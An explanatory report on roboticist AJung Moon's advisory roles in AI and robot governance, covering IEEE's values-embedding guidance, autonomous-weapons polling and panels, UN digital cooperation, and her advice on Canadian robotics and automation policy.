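# AJung Moon's advisory work on AI and robot governance

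## Who is AJung Moon, and what roles has she held in AI governance?

AJung Moon is a Korean-Canadian roboticist and an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montréal. She studies how robots and AI systems influence the way people move, behave and make decisions. She has also advised the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, a professional body that publishes technical standards), an international panel on autonomous weapons, a United Nations panel and the Canadian government. Much of this work belongs to roboethics, the study of ethical questions about the design and use of robots. AI governance is a wider term for the laws, standards, guidelines and institutions that governments, companies and professions use to try to steer what AI systems do.

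### Research and the Open Roboethics Institute

Moon trained as a mechanical engineer at the University of British Columbia, where she earned a master's degree in 2012 and a doctorate in 2017. She specialized in nonverbal communication and designed hand gestures and gaze cues that help robots work with people, as IEEE's *A Conversation with...AJung Moon* describes. One line of experiments examined what happens when a person and a robot arm reach for the same object and the arm hesitates the way a person's hand would. In another, Moon and her colleagues studied how the direction of a robot's gaze affected the timing of handovers when it gave objects to people.

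Whoever programs a robot arm has to decide whether it hesitates and lets a person take an object, or carries on and takes the object itself. Moon was already treating hesitation as a matter of ethics as well as safety in a 2010 workshop paper.

In 2012, while still a student, she founded the Open Roboethics initiative, now the Open Roboethics Institute (ORI), to find out what the public thought about such choices. It began as a website. *Roboethics info Database* (2013), a notice in the journal *Industrial Robot*, described a new wiki that grew out of a talk Moon had given at We Robot 2012, the first meeting of a conference on robot law and policy. ORI calls her its founder, but IEEE called her a co-founder in its 2016 committee lists. ORI also thanks several founding members and advisors, including the roboticists Gianmarco Veruggio and Fiorella Operto.

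Between 2012 and 2016 the group ran public opinion polls on robots in the home, self-driving vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision on each strike. The weapons work led Moon to deliver ORI's statement to a meeting of the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on 13 November 2015, according to Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015).

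ORI became a non-profit corporation in 2017, with Moon, Jason Millar and Shalaleh Rismani as directors. Moon also ran a consultancy, Generation R, that analysed the ethics of clients' algorithms and robots. The consulting led to a step-by-step method for drawing up an ethics strategy for an AI project, which ORI released as a free toolkit in 2019. Moon handed over the leadership in 2022 and remains an advisor. Rismani is now executive director.

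Moon directs the Responsible Autonomy and Intelligent System Ethics (RAISE) lab at McGill. The lab studies how autonomous systems affect human decisions and aims to give developers practical tools for responsible design. From May 2020 to April 2025, one of its projects looked for effects that robots have on the behaviour of people who interact with them. Moon is also a core academic member of Mila, the Montréal AI research institute.

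### Her public roles

| Body | Moon's role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems | Executive committee member; co-chair of the committee on embedding values | On the executive committee in December 2016 and in 2019; co-chair in December 2016, but not in 2019; present membership unconfirmed |
| International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) | Panel member | From 2017; end date unconfirmed |
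| UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | Senior Advisor | Expected to end in June 2019; start date unconfirmed |
| Government of Canada Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | Member | 2019–2021, by her own account |
| Canadian Robotics Council | Co-chair, Research and Training Committee | Some time before November 2026; exact dates unconfirmed |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | Chairholder | Appointment announced in November 2026 |

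On her own undated web page, Moon lists the IEEE and iPRAW positions as current. Neither entry is safe to take at face value.

IEEE's records document Moon's roles in the initiative up to 2019, but not after. IEEE launched the initiative in April 2016 to write guidance on autonomous and intelligent systems, its term for AI software and robots that act with some independence, and to propose new standards. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), the first public draft of that guidance, lists Moon as a member of the executive committee and as co-chair, with the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, of the committee on embedding values in machines. The finished first edition, published in 2019, still lists Moon on the executive committee, but it lists Rossi and the psychologist Bertram Malle as chairs of the values committee. IEEE has since relaunched the programme as "Global Initiative 2.0", and its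 page for the new version names no committee members. Moon's page uses the initiative's 2016 title, which IEEE had changed by the time of the first edition, so the entry may be out of date.

The iPRAW entry looks even older. The panel began in March 2017 and planned to finish by the end of 2018, according to iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017). It ran past that date, publishing a report on human control in August 2019, but that was still years before 2026. An Open Roboethics Institute biography from about 2018 also lists Moon as a panellist.

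That biography is also the best evidence for the timing of the UN post, because it describes her appointment as recent and lists her as on leave from ORI until June 2019. Her title was Senior Advisor to the panel, not panel member.

Only Moon's page gives 2019 to 2021 as the years she served on the Advisory Council. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, a news item of 20 November 2026, also reports that she has served on the council but gives no years. NEXT Canada's *Ajung Moon*, an undated profile, can mislead because it still describes her as serving on the council and running ORI.

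Moon's involvement with the Canadian Robotics Council is also drawn from the McGill item, again without dates. When Stemettes Zine profiled her in *Meet Dr AJung Moon* (2022), she was helping to organise a group with a similar name, the Canadian Robotics Network. The two may be related, but neither account connects them.

Moon's most recent role is a research chair in a programme run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). She was one of six new chairholders in November 2026. The federal government pays for the programme, which gives researchers long-term funding for their own work and for training students. The announcement does not give her a policy role.

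### What each kind of rule can require

These bodies produce different kinds of document, and the differences affect what their advice could achieve. Suppose a company sells a home robot with a camera and a microphone. The owner has accepted the terms of use, but the babysitter and the plumber have not, and most people would agree that the robot should tell visitors when it is recording. Can anyone make the company add a warning?

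Ethics guidelines are not binding. *Ethically Aligned Design* is full of firm language about what the creators of these systems "shall" do, but IEEE offers it to governments, businesses and the public for consideration, and organisations may adopt whichever parts they please. Even if a guideline advised that people near a robot should know when it is recording, designers would still have to decide whether a small light, a spoken announcement or a sticker on the front door was enough. Researchers can help with such decisions. Mila's page *AJung Moon* lists a publication on a design workshop in which 90 students in Mexico considered how a domestic robot should behave around people who use it daily but do not own it.

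A technical standard can settle such details. Alan Winfield, who served with Moon on the IEEE executive committee, and Matthew Studley describe a standard in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) as a document that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. It may be a specification, a test method, a procedure, a set of guidelines or a list of definitions. Typically, a manufacturer can conform to or measure against only the first three. For the home robot, a specification might call for a red light that comes on within half a second of recording starting and is visible from three metres away. A matching test method would fix the brightness of the room and where the observer stands.

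The company can still ignore all of it because standards are voluntary, unless a contract requires it to comply. If a large retailer agrees to stock the robots only if they have the light, the company has an obligation to the retailer to include it, but still has none to the plumber. IEEE's initiative was meant to contribute to standards as well as write guidance, and by 2023 it had led to six published standards, including one on transparency and one on data privacy.

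In certification, an independent body examines a product and gives written assurance that it meets specific requirements. Certification is voluntary unless the law requires it, as it often does for safety-critical machines. The assurance covers only those requirements, so our robot could pass every test of its red light and still send the recording to an advertiser.

An advisory council advises the government that set it up and has no power over the company. Its members might urge a minister to make warnings about recording compulsory, and the minister might then draft a bill, order another study or do nothing.

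A law can require the company to fit the warning whether or not it agrees, and can also put duties on sellers and owners. Regulators and courts can punish those who refuse. Laws often rely on standards for the technical detail. Winfield and Studley give the example of electrical wiring in Britain, where following the national wiring standard is the most widely accepted way to show compliance with the legislation.

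Winfield and Studley point out, however, that while a personal care robot in a British hospital or care home arguably comes under the workplace safety regulator, the same robot in a private house had no regulatory oversight when they wrote, and no agency was responsible for investigating accidents there. Their concern is physical safety. Privacy law is separate, varies by country, and may already limit what a home robot can record.

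Moon's advisory posts are all towards the voluntary end of this range. The IEEE initiative wrote guidance and proposed standards, iPRAW had no official role in the weapons talks it hoped to inform, and the UN panel and the Canadian council gave advice. Their work could have binding effect only if others adopted it.

### What a group report reveals about one member

Moon's own views are also hard to determine, because much of her advice went into documents that many people wrote together. A consensus report is weak evidence of what any one contributor thinks.

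In the home robot example, a committee of twenty might recommend the red light even if one member wanted a spoken warning in the visitor's language, another wanted a ban on recording guests, and a third thought the whole subject trivial. If they all accept the light, the report recommends it, and a reader cannot tell their views apart. Consensus tends to favour wording that nobody objects to strongly enough to block, which may be nobody's first choice.

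IEEE warns that its process does not necessarily reflect the views of every contributor, and says more than a thousand experts took part in the 2019 edition. When it reviewed the text, IEEE also considered its need to stay neutral in areas where it might later be active, which had little to do with what any individual author believed. iPRAW met under the Chatham House Rule, so participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. Its members sought consensus on their recommendations and remained free to give their personal views elsewhere.

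Membership is still some evidence of a person's views, because people do resign from committees whose conclusions they cannot stand. A co-chair also probably has more influence over the committee's chapter than an ordinary member. But it would be a mistake to attribute a line from *Ethically Aligned Design* to Moon.

Evidence of her views therefore comes in three grades. The strongest is what she says for herself in articles she wrote alone, talks, and interviews. For example, she told Stemettes Zine that a national robotics strategy was essential for Canada.

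A co-authored paper is some evidence of Moon's own views, since an author normally endorses the whole paper. But a colleague may have written any particular sentence, so the evidence is weaker when there are more authors. Moon's only co-author on a 2016 conference paper about public engagement over autonomous weapons was Jason Millar. *Responsible Humanoids*, a critique of the enthusiasm for human-shaped robots, has at least eleven authors besides her.

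Collective reports are the weakest evidence. They show what a body recommended while Moon was a member, and that she was willing to take part.

A few items fall between grades as evidence of Moon's views. She founded ORI and delivered its 2015 statement to the weapons convention herself, so that statement is better evidence than an ordinary committee report. The UN panel's report is worse evidence than most, because an advisor to a panel does not have to agree with its members' conclusions.

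## What did the international bodies she worked with recommend?

IEEE's committee on embedding values, which Moon helped lead, recommended that designers find out which rules a community follows, build those rules into the machine, and let outsiders check the result. The autonomous weapons panel, where she was one of many members, wanted people to keep control over the use of force. The UN panel on digital cooperation, which she advised but did not belong to, recommended against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

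### The IEEE values committee

Moon describes herself as the founder and co-chair of the committee. IEEE's December 2016 membership list confirms that she was a co-chair, in a group of 25, but does not identify her as the founder. The omission is a little odd because the list identifies two people on other committees as founding co-chairs, but it is weak evidence against her account.

Alan Winfield, who co-chaired another IEEE committee, recalled that most meetings were by phone and that the initiative went from nothing to a published draft within the year. The values chapter has one visible link to Moon's earlier work. To show that people rank values differently, the committee cited ORI's polls on care robots. One poll asked whether a robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, and respondents thought it depended on who owned the robot. The reference may have been suggested by Moon or by Mike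 Van der Loos, a committee member who had worked with her at the University of British Columbia.

### From a community's norms to a machine's behaviour

The committee started from the problem that nobody knows how to write "fairness" or "security" directly into software, while norms are easier to write in. A norm is a rule of behaviour that a community expects its members to follow, and the committee treated it as an instruction to act in a certain way in a certain setting. Its members hoped that a machine that followed enough of a community's norms would also reflect the community's values, even if no part of the program directly represented a value.

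They divided the work into three steps: identify the community's norms, implement them in the machine, and evaluate whether its behaviour fits them. Designers would repeat the steps as they learned more. One example of such a machine is a robot that carries medicines and blood samples around a hospital.

To identify the norms, the robot's designers could start with the law and the hospital's written policies. Unwritten rules, such as standing aside for stretchers, keeping noisy trolleys away from the wards at night and waiting outside a closed curtain, take more work to find. Designers would have to watch the corridors and talk to nurses, cleaners, patients and visitors. The committee thought a universal list of norms was unrealistic, since a self-driving car needs different norms from a care robot, and even two hospitals may differ. In the 2019 edition, IEEE added that the norms should represent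 vulnerable groups as well as the dominant one. In a hospital, designers could easily miss the needs of patients with dementia, who are harder to interview than staff.

To implement the norms, programmers have to make them exact. A motor controller can't act on "Don't crowd people", so a programmer might tell the robot to stay one metre from anyone walking and two metres from anyone on crutches. Programmers can write such rules by hand, but then the robot cannot adapt to situations they did not foresee. They can also let the robot learn from experience, but it might learn that people jump out of the way if it keeps moving. In a hybrid design, the learning system proposes an action and a separate set of fixed rules blocks anything forbidden. The committee did not choose among these approaches and called for more research on all of them.

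Norms also conflict. Suppose the robot reaches the lift with an urgent blood sample just as a man on crutches arrives, and there is room for only one of them. Letting him go first delays the sample, but going ahead of him breaks the rule about giving way. In 2016 the committee advised following the priorities shared by the larger groups affected, even where the designer or the client disagreed, and writing down the reasons. It hoped that a written rationale would make designers think harder and let outsiders follow their reasoning.

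Evaluation would start in a test area, with real staff and patients, and continue after the robot went into service. The robot does not have to behave exactly like a porter. People may expect it to wait for everyone, though they would not expect that of a doctor running to an emergency, and they are unlikely to mind if it works without a lunch break. The committee therefore aimed to make machine norms compatible with human ones rather than identical to them.

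Testers would also look for bias. In 2016 the committee gave the example of a system that assumes all humans have two arms, and in 2019 it noted that speech recognition was less accurate for women than for men. A hospital robot with both faults might fail to recognise an amputee as a person and misunderstand female nurses more often than male ones. The committee recommended bringing members of the affected groups into design and testing, since designers may not notice their own assumptions.

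Finally, a regulator or accident investigator has to be able to check the manufacturer's claims. The 2016 draft proposed something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would log changes to the system and what it did. In 2019 the committee wanted evaluators to say how strong their method was, because a mathematical proof can cover everything a system can do in a given range of situations, while fifty trial runs at the lift cover only those fifty. If the robot had learned how to behave in corridors from a large set of data, inspectors might be unable to get the data or understand the program, and trial runs might be all they had.

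### What changed by 2019

The 2016 draft did not fully resolve the risk that designers who copy a community's norms may also copy its prejudices. It recommended protecting vulnerable groups, but this could conflict with its advice to side with larger groups. For example, if most people in a hospital wanted a robot to hurry, their preference could override the needs of a man on crutches.

In the 2019 edition, by which time Moon was no longer co-chair, IEEE stated that universal human rights must limit the norms that designers implement. A robot should refuse a user's order to insult an ethnic group, because the wider community's norms override the user's. The committee thought that a racist or sexist community might have to be persuaded to accept machines that followed international law or humanitarian principles instead of its own norms. It did not say who would do the persuading, only that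 new democratic processes might be necessary.

The advice to favour larger groups also disappeared. Designers were now advised to study how people settle such conflicts among themselves and how they expect a machine to settle them, then apply the answer within the law. This is better, but it takes more work, and designers may find that people disagree.

Because norms shift, as they did when people began using mobile phones in public, the committee also recommended that a machine be able to ask for guidance when it is unsure and respond when people object. It said designers should tell users and the community about any new norm, because a system that learns norms without public or expert review can do harm. The 2016 draft had suggested that machines could learn users' changing priorities but had not set out these safeguards.

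A new section, based on the premise that failures will occur, recommended fixed safety components that could shut a system down or limit what it does. It also recommended a public database of harmful results. If the hospital robot caused a collision in Montréal, a hospital in Lyon could learn about it from the database.

### The standards that followed

Winfield and Studley listed the six voluntary standards that had come out of the initiative by 2023.

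| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | A process for dealing with ethical concerns during design |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems |
| IEEE 7002-2022 | Data privacy |
| IEEE 7005-2021 | How employers handle data about their workers |
| IEEE 7007-2021 | Formal definitions of concepts for ethical robotics |
| IEEE 7010-2020 | Assessing effects on human well-being |

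The series has since grown to include IEEE 7003-2024 on algorithmic bias and IEEE 7009-2024 on fail-safe design. IEEE normally keeps a standard active for ten years unless a revision replaces it, so the six in the table should still be current in 2026.

The values committee deserves only limited credit for the standards. IEEE had already approved the projects on ethical design, transparency and privacy when it published the 2016 draft, so the values chapter cannot have prompted those. The standards also leave some of the chapter's questions open. A company could use IEEE 7000 to organise its discussion of whether the robot or the man on crutches should take the lift first, but it would still have to decide.

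### Objections from the public and from philosophy

IEEE released a second draft in December 2017 and invited the public to criticise it. The replies, collected in *EADv2 Feedback*, include several good objections.

Sriraj Aiyer of University College London noticed that the earlier version presented Aristotle's idea of human flourishing as a goal but also stated that values differ between cultures. Aiyer thought the most feasible remedy was a new ethical framework for machines, drawn from Western and Eastern traditions. The 2019 edition was closer to another of Aiyer's suggestions, a fundamental set of values that people could modify or add to for local use.

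Emil Vlad, an engineer, wanted manufacturers to make machines as ethically neutral as possible and let users choose the values as settings. Vlad compared the ideal machine to a knife, which can do good or harm depending on who holds it. Adjustable values would help a manufacturer that sells to hospitals in thirty countries. But the manufacturer still has to set the robot's top speed and stopping distance before users choose their settings, and no choice of values will help if the sensors cannot detect a low wheelchair. Vlad was more successful with a more modest proposal, to borrow the plan-do-check-act cycle from quality management. The 2019 chapter includes the cycle as one possible aid to evaluation.

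Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, asked whether it made sense to add norms to machines at all, or whether everyone on a design team should think harder about the consequences of their work. I think this is the most serious comment, since a hospital robot could be perfectly polite and still replace the porter who was the only person to chat with a lonely patient that day.

Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, cited banking, car manufacturing and tobacco as industries that had regulated themselves badly, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased outside checks. The 2019 edition supports evaluation by regulators and independent testers, but IEEE cannot make a company admit them, so the objection still holds on this point.

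Vlad's knife raises an older philosophical question about whether an artefact can embody values at all. Some philosophers say no, and hold that the values belong only to the people who make and use it. Others say that an artefact embodies a value if its designers built it to serve that value and, because of that design, proper use does serve it. On this view, a robot that is meant to give way to wheelchairs but cannot see them does not embody the value its designers intended. If the robot gives way reliably until impatient staff switch the feature off, the design embodies the value but the hospital fails to realise it.

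This account suits the committee's approach because it does not require the robot to care about anyone. It also shows why a single test before delivery is not enough, since a robot that keeps learning may lose the good behaviour its designers gave it.

### Autonomous weapons

A separate IEEE committee, which did not include Moon, covered weapons in the 2016 draft. It recommended meaningful human control and records that would let investigators hold people accountable. IEEE left the chapter out of the 2019 edition, citing timing. Moon worked on the subject through ORI and iPRAW.

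The Open Roboethics initiative (ORI) released its survey on 9 November 2015, and Moon lists herself as lead researcher. ORI's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) compared autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones. According to Carleton University's *Roboethics Initiative Examines Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the questions behind the survey included which decisions people were comfortable handing to machines and whether robots should be allowed to make life-and-death decisions.

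More than a thousand people from 54 countries answered the survey. Corpuz-Bosshart (2015) reported in *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned* that 67 per cent wanted an international ban on these weapons, 56 per cent would prefer that nobody ever develop or use them, and more than eight in ten opposed using them for aggression.

These figures describe only the people who answered the survey. The thousand responses came from 54 countries, an average of about 20 per country, and ORI acknowledged in Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* that it did not have a representative number from each, so the headline overstates the results. Respondents were also self-selected. Robohub's *Should robots make life/death decisions* (2015) invited its readers to fill in the survey, and readers of a robotics website who click on such a link probably have stronger opinions than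 most people.

Millar and Moon (2016), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reviewed polls on military drones, including one by Moon's own group, ORI, and used evidence from moral psychology to show how framing might bias the answers. They were concerned, among other things, that some polls covered only particular applications and not what is distinctive about the technology. Someone who objects to a robot hunting people through a city may be happy for an automatic gun to shoot down a missile heading for a ship.

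Later polling makes the general result more believable. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) cites a December 2018 Ipsos survey in 26 countries, in which 61 per cent opposed such weapons, 22 per cent did not and 17 per cent were unsure. A repeat survey gave nearly the same results. Opposing a weapon is not quite the same as supporting a treaty against it, but both surveys found a majority on the same side.

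According to Robohub, the UN weapons meeting where Moon delivered ORI's statement ended with a decision to hold another informal discussion the following April.

iPRAW's advice was more technical. McGill University's page on Moon lists her as a co-author of six of the panel's reports from 2017 to 2019, on subjects from computing methods to ethics, and of a 2020 paper on export controls. The 2019 report on human control had 15 named authors, so it is weak evidence of what she in particular thought.

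In that report the panel put human control at the centre of any regulation and gave it two main parts. People need to understand the situation, including what the weapon is doing and what is around it, and they need to be able to intervene. Both abilities must be built into the weapon and maintained while it is in use. Suppose an officer sends out a drone to look for tanks and a school bus drives into the area. The officer needs to be able to see the bus and abort the mission. This approach also avoids a long argument about how autonomous a weapon must be before the rules apply.

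The 2020 paper *LAWS and Export Control Regimes: Fit for Purpose?* examined the rules governments use to restrict sales of weapons and sensitive technology abroad. Such rules work best on physical goods that customs officers can inspect. Much of what makes a weapon autonomous is software, which people can send over the internet, and the same program that helps a delivery drone recognise a house may help a military drone recognise a target. Controls strict enough to catch the weapons would therefore also restrict a lot of harmless trade. Export controls also do not stop a country from building autonomous weapons for itself.

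In a three-page article, *Can Open Source Licenses Help Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons?* (2021), Lin and Moon considered what programmers could do. An open-source licence lets anyone copy and change a program on conditions set by its developers, who could, in principle, forbid its use in autonomous weapons. Robot builders rely heavily on shared code, so such a condition in the licence for a popular navigation program might apply to many companies, and the developers would not have to wait for a treaty.

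A licence that bars use in weapons would be hard to enforce. Developers would first have to discover that their code was inside a secret weapon, and then sue an arms company or a government, possibly in a foreign court. A manufacturer could also write its own version or use an older copy without the restriction. Such a licence also wouldn't count as open source under the most widely used definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, which does not accept licences that rule out particular fields of use. A restriction might still put off a company that cares about its reputation or has cautious lawyers, but it would do much less to stop an army that badly wants the weapon.

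The UN talks on autonomous weapons stalled in November 2020 but later resumed. In 2023, the states asked an expert group to work out elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in 2026. At the start of 2026, there were no binding rules on these weapons.

### The UN panel on digital cooperation

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation considered the much broader question of how governments, companies and others should work together on digital technology. Moon was a Senior Advisor to the panel, which published its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019.

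The panel recommended that designers of autonomous intelligent systems make it possible to explain the systems' decisions and to hold humans accountable for their use. It also called for audits and certification to check whether systems met engineering and ethical standards, and it opposed delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. Anyone who had worked on the IEEE draft or the ORI survey would have recognized these views, but many people held them by 2019, so the resemblance is not evidence that Moon wrote or proposed the recommendations.

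In 2020 the Secretary-General responded to the panel's work with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which proposed an advisory body on AI. The UN formed that body, the AI Advisory Body, in October 2023. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had no part in any of seven prominent AI governance efforts outside the UN. The report recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, and a network to give more countries access to expertise, computing power and data.

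They also proposed an exchange where standards organisations could compare their work, because these organisations had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". This is awkward for IEEE, which had published a transparency standard in 2021, because two companies could each meet such a standard and mean different things by "transparency".

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025. IISD reported that it appointed 40 experts to serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The advisory body proposed that the panel publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, which governments would be free to ignore. The report would be similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessments of climate research.

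## What has she urged Canada to do about AI and robots?

Moon wants Canada to use more robots, under a national plan that gives workers a say before their employers buy the machines. More recently, she has warned that the owners of these robots may depend on software that a few foreign companies control. These positions come from testimony, articles and a policy brief with her name on them. There is almost no record of what she personally advised in her most official Canadian post, on the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence.

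### The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence

Navdeep Bains, the minister of innovation, science and economic development, announced the council on 14 May 2019. The Government of Canada (2019) asked it to advise on how to build on the country's strengths in AI, find economic growth that would benefit all Canadians, and make sure AI reflected Canadian values. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, and Foteini Agrafioti, chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada, co-chaired it. The other 13 members included Geoffrey Hinton, several technology executives, two law professors and Moon, the only one listed from an organisation devoted to robots.

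The announcement named only one working group, on making money from Canadian-owned AI and data analytics. A second group, on public awareness, consulted people across the country in spring 2021. It recommended literacy campaigns, continuing public dialogues and a network for people working on AI awareness, with a focus on under-represented communities. These recommendations resemble ORI's work, but that alone does not show that Moon contributed to them.

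The published summaries of the council's meetings cover little, if any, of Moon's term, and they do not attribute opinions to named members. *Meeting summaries*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that leads on AI policy, begins with a meeting on 17 November 2021. Moon gives 2021 as her last year on the council, so at most one of these meetings fell within her term. At that meeting, intelligence officials briefed members on research security and the public awareness group presented its recommendations.

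Moon had left the council by the time it gave its later advice. In 2023, members discussed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, and worried that two years was too long to wait between the bill becoming law and the first enforcement. At another meeting, members suggested taxing the use of systems that replace people. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Canada still had no comprehensive AI law when the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives published *Pre-trained in an AI governance vacuum*.

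ISED lists no council meetings between November 2023 and June 2025. According to ISED, the government set up a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group after the launch of the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and a temporary AI Strategy Task Force that began work in September 2025. The task force finished after the government launched its new strategy, AI for All, in June 2026. On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney added a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on the strategy's goals. The 2019 council still exists, and ISED describes the new one as a complement to it.

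### Advice to the Senate

Moon's Senate testimony is a better record of what she tells politicians. On 4 May 2017, two years before she joined the council, she testified alone to a committee studying robots, 3D printing and AI in health care. The Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology* (2017) include her answers to senators' questions.

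Senator Tony Dean worried that ethicists and governments would never catch up with the technology. Moon's main answer was to train designers to make better decisions even where no rule existed. She also thought companies should state their values openly. For instance, no regulation limited how long a care home could leave an elderly person alone with a therapy robot, so the manufacturer could adopt its own policy on human contact. This is practical, but it relies on manufacturers' goodwill, and a manufacturer that sells robots to understaffed care homes has a reason to keep its policy vague.

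Another senator asked whether the medical and nursing associations could oversee health care robots. Moon preferred to start with oversight of robotics and AI as a whole and then add rules for particular fields, because the same technology is used in many products. Separate overseers for hospitals, warehouses and roads would repeat a lot of each other's work.

She was less sure what to do about privacy. She told the senators that robots are "essentially cameras on wheels", and that a guardian who accepted a care home's privacy terms before the home had robots has not agreed to be filmed by one, or to have a relative filmed. But residents respond better to a robot that greets them by name, which it can do only if it collects data that identifies them. Moon knew of no comprehensive guidance to help designers with this trade-off.

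Moon also effectively asked for funding. ORI had survived on volunteers and on her doctoral scholarship, which she had won for research that had little to do with ethics. She explained that work on the ethics of engineering fell between the agencies that fund science and those that fund health research. The government had just committed $125 million to a national AI strategy, and she had not seen how small groups like hers would fit into it. Her group stood to benefit from new funding, but the gap she described may still have been real.

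### The case for a national robotics strategy

Moon made her most enthusiastic case for robots in *Canada Needs More Robots*, an article for Maclean's. She had moved to Canada from South Korea as a teenager, hoping to put a robot in every home, and had since watched South Korea reach the world's highest ratio of robots to workers. In the article, she imagined robots thinning remote forests to reduce wildfire risk while autonomous trucks hauled away the logs, and robotic kitchens cooking for residents of seniors' homes under a human chef's supervision.

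Moon wanted a national plan setting out what Canadians want robots to do, how companies should design and deploy them, and which policies would reduce the risks. Her model was the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which she credited with helping build a thriving AI sector. She also cited a 2018 report by Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, which found that automation can bring heavier workloads, more surveillance and less secure jobs. She concluded that employers should involve workers from the start of an automation project.

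The article's weakest claim is about jobs. Moon wrote that growth, innovation and jobs all increase wherever companies deploy robots. Her main evidence was a study of Spanish manufacturers over 27 years, in which firms that adopted robots created more jobs than competitors that did not. The description matches *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, which covers 1990 to 2016. They estimated that adopting robots raised a firm's output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and its employment by about 10 per cent.

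The same study found substantial job losses at firms that did not adopt robots. Suppose two furniture factories employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 80. Comparing the two makes robots seem to create jobs, but the factories now employ ten fewer people in total. Job gains at firms that adopt robots therefore cannot show whether robots raise or lower employment overall. The Spanish results do not show that jobs fell across the whole economy either, since cheaper furniture also leaves customers with money to spend elsewhere.

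Regional studies can measure some of these effects. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The effects in Canada might be better or worse, and the industrial robots of the 1990s were very different from a machine that can stock shelves. Still, Moon's claim was too strong. Her other figure, that robot investment accounted for 10 per cent of growth in GDP per person in OECD countries from 1993 to 2016, does not support that claim, because an economy can grow while some workers become worse off.

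Supporters of a robotics strategy in Canada often rely on the same kind of evidence. The University of Toronto's *Robotics experts gather in Toronto to chart the sector's future*, an account of a 2024 symposium, cites a Statistics Canada finding, also about adopters, that firms with robots tend to grow their workforce.

The Canadian Robotics Council, where Moon has co-chaired a committee, organised the symposium. She traces the council to 2021, when roboticists from different provinces started to meet, while the university's robotics institute, which co-founded it, dates the launch to 2022. It became a non-profit in 2023. More than 160 people attended the 2024 meeting, and in its report on the meeting the council called for a national robotics strategy, as Kronfli describes in *Robotics skills-training can tackle productivity crisis*. The council also suggested tax credits for companies that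 buy robots, help for small firms automating for the first time, and a test centre where those firms could see robots working.

The economic worry behind this is real, since Canada ranked 15th among the top 20 countries for industrial robot adoption and the Bank of Canada had called the country's low productivity an emergency. But the council represents robotics companies and research labs, which would benefit from a policy of buying more robots.

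Canada's AI strategy, AI for All, names manufacturing and robotics as one of five sectors where the government will concentrate investment, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. This partly answers the call for a separate robotics strategy but still falls well short of one.

### The 2025 brief on jobs

The government held a public consultation on its AI strategy from 26 September to 31 October 2025, according to CADE's *Canada launches AI Strategy Task Force and opens public consultation* (2025). Moon co-wrote a submission with Shalaleh Rismani of ORI, Shane Saunderson of McMaster University and Hallie Siegel, chief executive of the Canadian Robotics Council.

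*How Canada Should Navigate the Tension Between Jobs and AI-Driven Automation*, by Rismani, Moon and two colleagues, has a more worried tone than the Maclean's piece, though with four authors the change may not be Moon's. They treat it as settled that, whichever forecast of job losses proves right, robots will change or eliminate people's jobs and concentrate power in the hands of whoever develops and owns the fleets, mostly outside Canada. The brief repeats the earlier advice to involve workers early and cites the same Unifor report.

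According to the brief, companies often waste money when they leave workers out. For example, a cabinet maker with forty employees might buy a robot to sand doors without asking its sanders, and learn only after delivery that they also check each door for cracks, which the robot can't do. Most firms have no formal process for consulting workers, according to the brief. Engagement takes time that small companies can't spare, firms don't know who should speak for the workers, and the workers may not trust management.

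To fix this, the authors first propose "automation stewards", workers trained to guide a robotics project from the start. The federal and provincial governments would create and support the role. At the cabinet maker, a steward would represent the sanders while the owner was still comparing robots, check that the choice was safe and good for the staff, and build expertise for the firm's next project. The brief does not explain who would choose the steward or what would happen if the steward objected to a purchase. The authors worry that participation could become merely symbolic, and a steward whom the owner can fire may prefer to agree with the owner.

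They also want shared places where companies, workers and researchers can try out robots together. CENGN, a federally funded technology centre, runs eight "Living Labs" that could serve this purpose. Young companies use them to test network and digital products in realistic conditions. The labs would also assess effects on society and involve workers in development, so a robot maker could learn about the cracked doors before it sold anything. Governments would also pay to train start-ups to consult workers, possibly using ORI's own ethics toolkit.

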